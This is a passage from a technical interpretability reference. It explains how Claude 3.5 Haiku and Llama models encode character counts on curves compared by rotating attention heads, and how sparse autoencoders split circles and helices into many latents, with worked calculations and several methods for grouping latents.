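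In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix-like curve for character counts at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, where three components explain 96.8% of the variance in the average activations. They also trained the model to answer month questions better. After training, its activations at layer 18, where the model adds, fitted circles with base-10 periods more closely. R² rose by an average of 0.23 for these periods, compared with about 0.04 for others.

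### Adding straight pieces into a curve

Haiku builds its curve mainly from the outputs of attention heads. In layer 0, each important head writes almost along a single direction, and only the sum of their outputs is curved. Five of these heads predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in layer 0 attends only to the last line break and pushes the estimated character count towards 5 to 20. Later in the line, it spreads its attention over recent tokens and pushes the estimate towards 40, with a correction if those tokens are unusually long or short. Other heads do the same at different distances. This directly supports the additive reading, since the model makes a curved code by adding nearly one-dimensional contributions.

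### Turning one count against another

Haiku stores the width of the previous line at the line-break token, on a second curve. To determine whether the current line is nearly full, it has to compare that width with the current character count. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix and an earlier token's by another, then takes the dot product of the results. A high dot product makes the head attend to the earlier token.

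Gurnee and colleagues found *boundary heads* whose matrices rotate one curve relative to the other. Before the rotation, the probe directions for a count and the equal width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. In the space where the boundary head compares them, the similarity reaches almost 1, and each count matches a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

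On a circle of period T, turning the count i forward by d characters gives the dot product

cos(2π(k − i − d)/T)

where k is the line width. The result is highest when exactly d characters remain. With T = 150 and d = 8, a turn of 19.2 degrees aligns 42 with 50, and also 92 with 100. On the circle of period 75, the same shift takes 38.4 degrees. One fixed matrix can therefore detect the approaching edge at any width. Most rippled curves, including those from the simulation, don't allow this, because no linear map slides them along themselves. The rotation is thus further evidence for waves, besides the variance they explain.

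The researchers argue that a code along a single line could not support this comparison, because multiplying 40 by 50 gives 2,000 and multiplying 90 by 100 gives 9,000, though ten characters remain in both cases. This seems slightly too strong, because if the activations also contain a constant, the head can compute i − k, and attention can turn that into a threshold. Hindupur and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 compares two numbers using a single direction for each.

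Their argument from precision is more convincing. To keep 150 positions distinguishable along a line, the model would need very long vectors for the high counts, and the normalisation between layers would remove much of that length. A curve can keep neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about equally long.

A single boundary head's output is nearly one-dimensional, which is not enough to distinguish every count of remaining characters. The first head, for example, responds almost identically when 5 and when 17 characters remain. Two other heads apply different rotations, and their outputs vary most where the first head's output does not. Together, the three heads' outputs form an evenly spaced curve representing the number of characters remaining, and two components explain 92% of its variance.

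The last step, deciding whether the next word fits on the line, is linear. Late in the model, Haiku represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with only moderate curvature. The activation contains the sum of these two representations, and a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary ranks a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's guesses about the next word, not from the counting.

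### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether Haiku uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first erased the main components of the count from one early layer. Compared with erasing a random subspace of the same size, this made prediction much worse only where the next token was a line break.

The researchers then changed the model's internal character count in the aluminum example. At the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The same kind of swap in the two-dimensional space that represents characters remaining also controlled the prediction.

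A third test changed the text instead of the activations. Code diffs use the string "@@" as a marker, and some of the counting heads attend to it as they would to a line break. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, with the line length unchanged, drew those heads' attention away from the real line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had only a moderate effect. Pairs that drew more attention from the heads tended to disrupt the prediction more, as expected if the heads work as described.

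These experiments show that the model depends on the count subspace and on these heads, but they provide less evidence about how much the exact shape of the curve matters. Todd and colleagues tested the importance of shape in Llama-3.1-8B by training a small set of added weights to move the layer 5 activations onto an ideal helix, with no reward for correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. But when they copied the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6 while hardly changing how well the activations fitted a helix. An imperfect helix therefore does not seem to be the main source of Llama's errors.

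The comparison of two curves also appears in tasks other than line breaking. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) found three heads in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct that track how much of a sentence remains when a prompt asks for an exact number of words. These heads compare a curve for the current position with one for the target length, both of which show the same ringing. The heads also respond near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, where the model has to infer the length.

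### Ten features or one curve

Before finding the curve, Gurnee and colleagues tried probes and patching, with little success, partly because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They made progress with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Ten of its units, or latents, respond to the character count, each over its own range, such as 35 to 55 characters. The ranges widen as the count grows, and they overlap, so two latents are active at most counts. Together, the ten latents closely reconstruct the 150 averages.

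The researchers therefore give two descriptions of the same code:

| | Ten features | One curve |
|---|---|---|
| The current count | Which features are active, and how strongly | A position along the curve |
| Ringing | Interference between features that share dimensions | The effect of packing the curve into few dimensions |
| A boundary head | Many weights between count features and width features | A rotation |

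The features were better for discovery. They revealed the separate steps on a single prompt without anyone having to guess the variables first, and they cover steps with no known curve, such as choosing the word "aluminum". They also preserve some detail that the averages hide. For example, three latents respond to roughly the same range of counts, but one responds more strongly on long lines and another responds most near the end of a line.

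The curve gives a much shorter account of the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues say that describing the comparison only through features imposes a "complexity tax", because one rotation becomes a large set of separate interactions. After finding one boundary head, they also used the curve to predict that there would be others, since a single head could not supply enough curvature, and they found them.

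There is weak evidence for both descriptions. Crosscoders of three sizes divided the counts into very similar ranges, which suggests that the division into separate features isn't arbitrary, although a training method can itself split a continuous curve into pieces. The reconstruction from ten latents has mild kinks near the latents' directions, like a smooth curve drawn in segments, which slightly favours a continuous curve. However, more latents with narrower ranges would make the kinks smaller.

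The paper's results are compatible with both descriptions, and the researchers present them as two views of one object. The interventions could not distinguish between the descriptions, because they insert average activations that both reproduce. The rotation and the final boundary could not either, because both operations are linear, and a linear operation gives the same result however we divide a vector into parts. A nonlinear step that singled out particular counts would be better evidence for separate features. The model's neurons could perform such a step, but the researchers left them out of their analysis of how Haiku builds the count, because attention heads affect the count four times as much.

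## What sparse autoencoders recover from circles and helices

The ten latents that cover the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be ten features or ten pieces of one curve. The same ambiguity arises for weekdays, months and years. Sparse autoencoders trained on a curve tend to learn latents that each respond to a short stretch of it, whether or not the language model uses those stretches as separate features. A circle is simple enough that we can work out by hand why this happens.

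### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation x into a long list of latent values f, then rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(E·x + b)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

The matrix E and the constants b form the *encoder*, which sets how active each latent is. The ReLU keeps latent values from going below zero. The directions d and the constant vector c form the *decoder*. Autoencoders usually have many more latents than the activations have dimensions. For Mistral 7B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions, Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on over a billion tokens of text.

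In the standard design, training adjusts the encoder and the decoder by gradient descent to lower this loss, averaged over all activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the *L1 penalty*, weighted by λ, which pushes most latent values to zero. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller. Instead of using this penalty, *TopK* autoencoders keep the k highest latent values for each activation and set the rest to zero.

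### The unit circle by hand

The calculation below is original to this reference. It uses points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and N latents whose directions are also evenly spaced around it.

Two active latents can rebuild any point exactly, as long as N is at least 3. Each point lies between two neighbouring directions and is a weighted sum of them. With N = 4, the point at 45 degrees is 0.71 times the direction at 0 degrees plus 0.71 times the direction at 90 degrees.

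If only one latent can be active, the best choice is the one with the nearest direction. For a point at an angle φ from that direction, the best latent value is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. Averaging over the stretch that each latent covers gives

mean squared error = 1/2 − (N/4π)·sin(2π/N)

| Latents (N) | Mean squared error, one active | Mean sum of latent values, two active | Cosine similarity of neighbouring directions |
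|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.293 | 1.65 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.27 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 1.07 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.032 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

Adding latents helps whether one or two are active at a time. With one active, the error falls roughly as 3.3/N², where N is the number of latents. With two active, the error is always zero, but adding latents lowers the sum of their values and therefore the L1 penalty. The sum cannot go below 1, because directions of length 1 cannot reach a point at distance 1 from the origin if their latent values sum to less than 1.

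The ten digits on a number circle are a special case because ten latents, one pointing at each digit, rebuild all ten points exactly, with one latent active at a time and activations that sum to 1, the lowest possible total. Four latents along the two axes would also rebuild the points exactly, but their activations would sum to 1.26 on average. An ordinary encoder can produce the ten-latent solution. The score for 7 used earlier is 1.00 for the digit 7 and at most 0.81 for the others, so subtracting 0.81 and multiplying by 5.24 gives a latent that equals 1 for 7 and 0 for every other digit. A researcher looking through these latents would find "ends in 0", "ends in 1" and so on through "ends in 9", and could reasonably conclude that the model has ten separate features, even though the code consists of only one cosine and one sine.

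Engels and colleagues trained autoencoders on points spread continuously around a circle. With ten latents, the latents' directions spread around the circle, and only some latents were active for each point. With two latents, both were always active, and the decoder's constant c shifted the circle because latent values cannot be negative.

### When tiling crowds out rarer features

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask how tiling one feature affects an autoencoder's ability to represent others. They trained ReLU autoencoders, using an L1 penalty, on points from the unit circle. As they added latents, each latent was active on a shorter arc and the total loss fell slightly, levelling off only after dozens of latents.

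An autoencoder has a limited number of latents, so each latent used for a circle leaves one fewer for other features. Suppose only one latent can be active per feature. By the formula above, an eleventh latent on the circle lowers the circle's error by 0.0055, while the first latent for a new yes-or-no feature lowers that feature's error by 1. Ignoring the penalty, the eleventh latent reduces total error more if the circle is active more than about 180 times as often as the new feature.

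Michaud and colleagues turn this trade-off into a scaling law. They assume that each latent serves one feature, that the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents falls as n^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents. If β is smaller, the common features take up a growing share of the latents. In one simulation, only the most common feature was a curve or surface, and an autoencoder with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

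It is unclear whether real autoencoders have this problem. Michaud and colleagues estimated α at about 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly latents become rarer in Gemma Scope, a set of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. But the slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, would make α negative in their formula, which would rule out the problem for any positive β. They also looked for latents with nearly identical directions in Gemma Scope and found few. However, neighbouring latents on a circle have a cosine similarity above 0.97 only if the circle has at least 26 latents, so this check would miss a circle tiled with only ten.

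The strongest evidence against crowding out, in their view, comes from circles and spheres whose points lie at varying distances from the centre. On these, the autoencoders stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension, one for each sign, so about four for a circle. The encoder is a likely reason, because a latent that responds to a narrow range of angles needs a threshold, and a threshold suits only one distance. At half the usual distance, the latent for the digit 7 above would never be active, and at twice the distance it would also respond to 6 and 8. Features that satisfy Olah's scaling condition also vary in distance from the centre, so they should be harder for this kind of autoencoder to tile. A TopK autoencoder avoids this problem if it has no thresholds, because doubling an activation does not change the order of its latent values.

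A proof by Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, supports this explanation. They leave out the encoder and choose the best latent values separately for each input. Adding a direction then always lowers the loss if points are spread evenly over a circle or sphere and the L1 penalty is small enough, even when the existing directions already reconstruct every point. They also show that if fewer latents can be active at once than the feature has dimensions, the number of latents required grows without limit as the allowed error shrinks.

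Neither result covers their own experiment with TopK autoencoders, which have no L1 penalty. These autoencoders were trained on a circle, a sphere and a helix. Each was allowed four active latents, enough to rebuild each shape from a few fixed directions, but the latents still divided each shape into local regions.

### Clustering latents by direction

If an autoencoder splits a circle into many latents, researchers have to put the pieces back together. Engels and colleagues argue that the pieces should have similar directions. An autoencoder with only two latents for an irreducible two-dimensional feature would need both to be active nearly all the time, since otherwise many points would lie along one direction and the feature would be a mixture. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so a large autoencoder is likely to learn many latents in the same plane, and neighbours among them will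 point in similar directions. The argument leads to a search procedure:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the directions of all pairs of latents, and group similar ones into clusters.
2. For each cluster, run the autoencoder on many activations, with every latent outside the cluster set to zero. Skip the activations for which no latent in the cluster is active.
3. Plot the reconstructions along their main principal components, or compute the separability and mixture indices for them.

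In a test of the procedure on artificial activations from two circles in perpendicular planes, an autoencoder with 64 latents learned directions in the two planes, and clustering recovered both circles almost exactly.

For GPT-2, they grouped about 25,000 latents with spectral clustering, a standard method. Mistral had too many latents for that method, so they linked each latent to the two with the most similar directions, deleted links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a cluster. A much lower threshold merged all the latents into one cluster, and a much higher one left each latent in its own cluster.

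This method finds a circle only if the latents tile it closely enough. When seven latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a similarity of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 links them all into one ring, even though latents on opposite sides point in nearly opposite directions. When four latents are at right angles, neighbours have a similarity of 0, so the method would put them in four separate clusters and miss the circle.

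### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an autoencoder can represent a curve or surface.

- **Capture:** one small, fixed group of latents rebuilds every point to within a small error. The group can have no more latents than the shape has dimensions, which means two for a circle and three for a helix with one period.
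- **Shattering:** different stretches activate almost entirely different latents, as when one latent out of ten is active at each point of a circle.
- **Dilution:** several latents are active on each stretch and overlap with those on neighbouring stretches, but no small group covers the whole shape.

Two latents can capture a circle centred on zero only if the decoder's constant term shifts the circle, and that constant would be wrong for every input where the circle is inactive. Three latents would be a more realistic minimum.

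Bhalla and colleagues first tested the three categories on artificial data. They placed 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and three-turn helices, in a 128-dimensional space. Each input was the sum of points from four of the shapes. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 latents, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active.

The test for capture kept only the few latents whose decoder directions best explained each shape, and measured how much of the shape's variance the reconstruction still explained (R²). Two latents that captured a circle would give an R² of 1. In the circle example worked out by hand, which has ten latents with one active at a time, keeping two latents would give 0.19 and keeping all ten would give 0.97.

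This score was highest with about four active latents. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents, and with many more, redundant latents covered each shape. Four latents were not necessarily enough, though, because the shapes have 2.6 dimensions on average, and rebuilding four of them exactly would usually take around ten active latents.

### Five autoencoder types on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained autoencoders on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with either 32,768 or 65,536 latents. They compared five types:

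- standard autoencoders with an L1 penalty
- JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each latent
- TopK
- BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch of activations at once
- Matryoshka, which arranges latents in nested sets

The test concepts included weekdays, years, ages, temperatures and colours. R² kept rising well after the number of latents had passed the number of dimensions, then levelled off. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that current autoencoders do not represent these shapes with compact groups of latents and mostly dilute them. The R² curve averages over concepts and autoencoder types, so it doesn't show the result for the weekday circle alone.

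For weekdays, individual latents responded to individual days. The boundaries between the regions where each latent was most active followed the angle in TopK autoencoders and straight lines in standard ones. The boundaries between days are therefore partly a product of the autoencoder.

Years lie on a helix in this model. Most of the autoencoders learned one latent for each last digit, active every ten years, along with latents for the decade. If two latents can be active at once, ten for the last digit and about twenty for the decades are enough to cover the 199 years in the test, which would otherwise need one latent each. This split matches the calculation for the number helix in GPT-J, which came close to separating a number's last digit from its size. The split supports that separation more strongly than it supports ten separate digit features, because a continuous circle of period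 10 would also produce latents that are active every ten years.

Bhalla and colleagues also compared the latents that different autoencoders learned. The latents' directions matched only weakly, and their activity on random text matched only slightly better. But on inputs from a single concept, the latents of different autoencoders gave very similar sets of coordinates. Separate one-dimensional features should produce latents that match more closely across autoencoders, though some of the differences come from comparing different types of autoencoder. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* reports more stability in text-embedding models, where about 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all the larger ones.

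### Why direction is a poor guide

Latents for one curve can have very different directions, so Bhalla and colleagues tested other ways of grouping them. They took the three latents that best represented each of three concepts, colours, weekdays and temperature, and compared five measures of similarity for all pairs:

- the cosine similarity of their directions
- the probability that one is active when the other is
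- the correlation between their values
- pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two latents are active together with what chance would predict
- the coupling between them in an Ising model

Conditional co-activation and the Ising couplings separated the three concepts most clearly, while cosine similarity and correlation failed to separate them. This is evidence against the clustering method of Engels and colleagues, which uses only cosine similarity.

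Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the similarity of two latents' directions does not determine whether they are active together, even in an autoencoder that reconstructs every activation perfectly. Two latents can have the same direction and never be active together, or have perpendicular directions and always be active together.

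Still, the comparison involved only nine latents and put the direction method at a disadvantage. Three latents evenly spaced around a ring have a cosine similarity of −0.5 with each other, but the Mistral method could still link them through the latents in between. The earlier clustering did find real rings, and its errors are more likely to be rings it missed, which could partly explain why Engels and colleagues found so few.

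### How the Ising method works

The *Ising model* comes from physics, where it describes magnets whose atoms each point up or down and influence one another. Bhalla and colleagues replace each atom with a latent, and set sᵢ to 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it is not. The model gives each pattern of active and inactive latents a probability proportional to

exp( Σ Jᵢⱼ·sᵢ·sⱼ + Σ hᵢ·sᵢ )

where the first sum runs over all pairs. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. The *coupling* Jᵢⱼ is positive if two latents tend to be active together, negative if they tend to exclude each other, and zero if they are independent once we know the state of all the others.

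For just two latents, the coupling is a quarter of the logarithm of an odds ratio:

J = ¼·ln( P(both)·P(neither) / (P(only the first)·P(only the second)) )

Suppose two latents are each active on 1% of tokens. If they are independent, both are active on one token in 10,000, and J is 0. If both are active on one token in 200, J is 1.32. If both are active on one in 100,000, J is −0.58. Detecting a negative coupling between rare latents therefore takes a lot of text.

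With more latents, the model can separate direct from indirect links. For example, latents for "December" and "Christmas" might be active together only because each tends to be active with a latent for winter. They would be positively correlated, but their coupling would be zero once the model accounts for the winter latent.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Record which latents are active on each input, ignoring how strongly.
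2. Fit the couplings so that the state of each latent is as predictable as possible from the states of the others, with a penalty that removes weak couplings.
3. Divide the latents into communities with strong couplings inside them, whether positive or negative.
4. Keep the communities whose latent values vary mainly along a few principal components.

The signs of the couplings indicate how the autoencoder represents a shape. They should be mostly positive for capture, mostly negative for shattering and mixed for dilution. On the artificial data, the couplings divided the latents into groups that matched the true shapes, most cleanly with 8 to 16 active latents.

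Applied to a BatchTopK autoencoder for Llama, the method found communities for temperature, colours and political bias without using labels. It also found one for measurement error and uncertainty in scientific text, which the researchers had not been looking for. Their examples don't include weekdays or years, so they have not shown that the method works on the rings. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of grouping after training "a workaround, not a solution", because latents that respond to several things blur the couplings.

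### Autoencoders with groups built in

Dalili and Mahdavi replace each of the autoencoder's latents with a small group of directions that switch on and off together, and they limit the number of active groups instead of active latents. Values within a group can be positive or negative without using more of that limit, so a single group can represent a whole circle.

They compared the two designs on month names in Mistral. In an ordinary autoencoder, 77 latents responded to the names, and the 12 strongest accounted for only 28% of the activity, so the months were more scattered than they would be with one latent per month. In the grouped version, 8 groups responded, and the 2 strongest accounted for 67%. The averages for the twelve months formed a complete ring within the strongest group.

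The groups also influence the model's output. On the prompts tested, Mistral gave month names a total probability of 86.1%. Removing the part of the activation that lay in the month group's directions lowered this to 40.9%. Doing the same with another concept's group lowered it only to 84.7%.

In GPT-2, the researchers predicted which member of a family, such as weekdays or colours, an input contained. Their predictions were 86.2% accurate with one group of six directions and 68.9% accurate with up to six ordinary latents. The limit of six favours the groups, because six latents that each respond to one month do not distinguish between the other six months.

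However, a group may not be a single feature. One group in GPT-2 responded to weekdays, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of a six-dimensional space, so it may be a mixture of features. The design can also easily put twelve separate month features in one group, just as the ordinary design can easily split a circle into separate features.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) uses another design, whose latents are quadratic functions of the activation. For example, the sum of two squared coordinates is the same at every point on a circle, so a single latent can detect the whole circle.

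### Measurements on groups of latents

We can't tell from a list of latents whether a ring is one feature or several. Seven separate weekday features would give seven latents that are rarely active together, but so would a single circle on which the seven days are the only common points. The signs of the couplings don't help, because the latents would exclude each other in both cases.

Quantities that fill the whole curve, such as dates or colours, allow a better test. Researchers could train several autoencoders of the same type from different random starting points and compare where their latents fall on the curve. If months are separate features, latents should keep appearing at the same twelve places, even if larger autoencoders add others in between. If the time of year is a single continuous feature and the dates are evenly spread, the latents could all rotate together from one run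 to the next. When some values are more common than others, latents could fall in the same places in every run even on a continuous curve, which may be why the character-count ranges in Haiku hardly varied between crosscoders.

Researchers can also use a group of latents to define a subspace in which to examine the model's own activations. Bhalla and colleagues found that projecting activations onto a group's directions showed the continuous shape more faithfully than the autoencoder's reconstruction did. Researchers could choose groups by co-activation and compute the separability index on these projections. That would avoid two weaknesses of the original search, which grouped latents by how similar their directions were and used reconstructions that combine those directions only in non-negative amounts.

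Comparing the effects of latents on the model's output is harder. Suvorikova and colleagues measure causal similarity by how the output changes when they remove each latent's contribution. Two latents that are never active together always score zero, even if later layers use them in the same way. For a tiled ring, researchers would instead have to insert each latent's direction into the same prompts, then gradually turn the activation from one direction to the next. If the output stays almost constant near each latent's direction and changes quickly in between, as it did around the weekdays in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, later layers are treating the latents as separate values.
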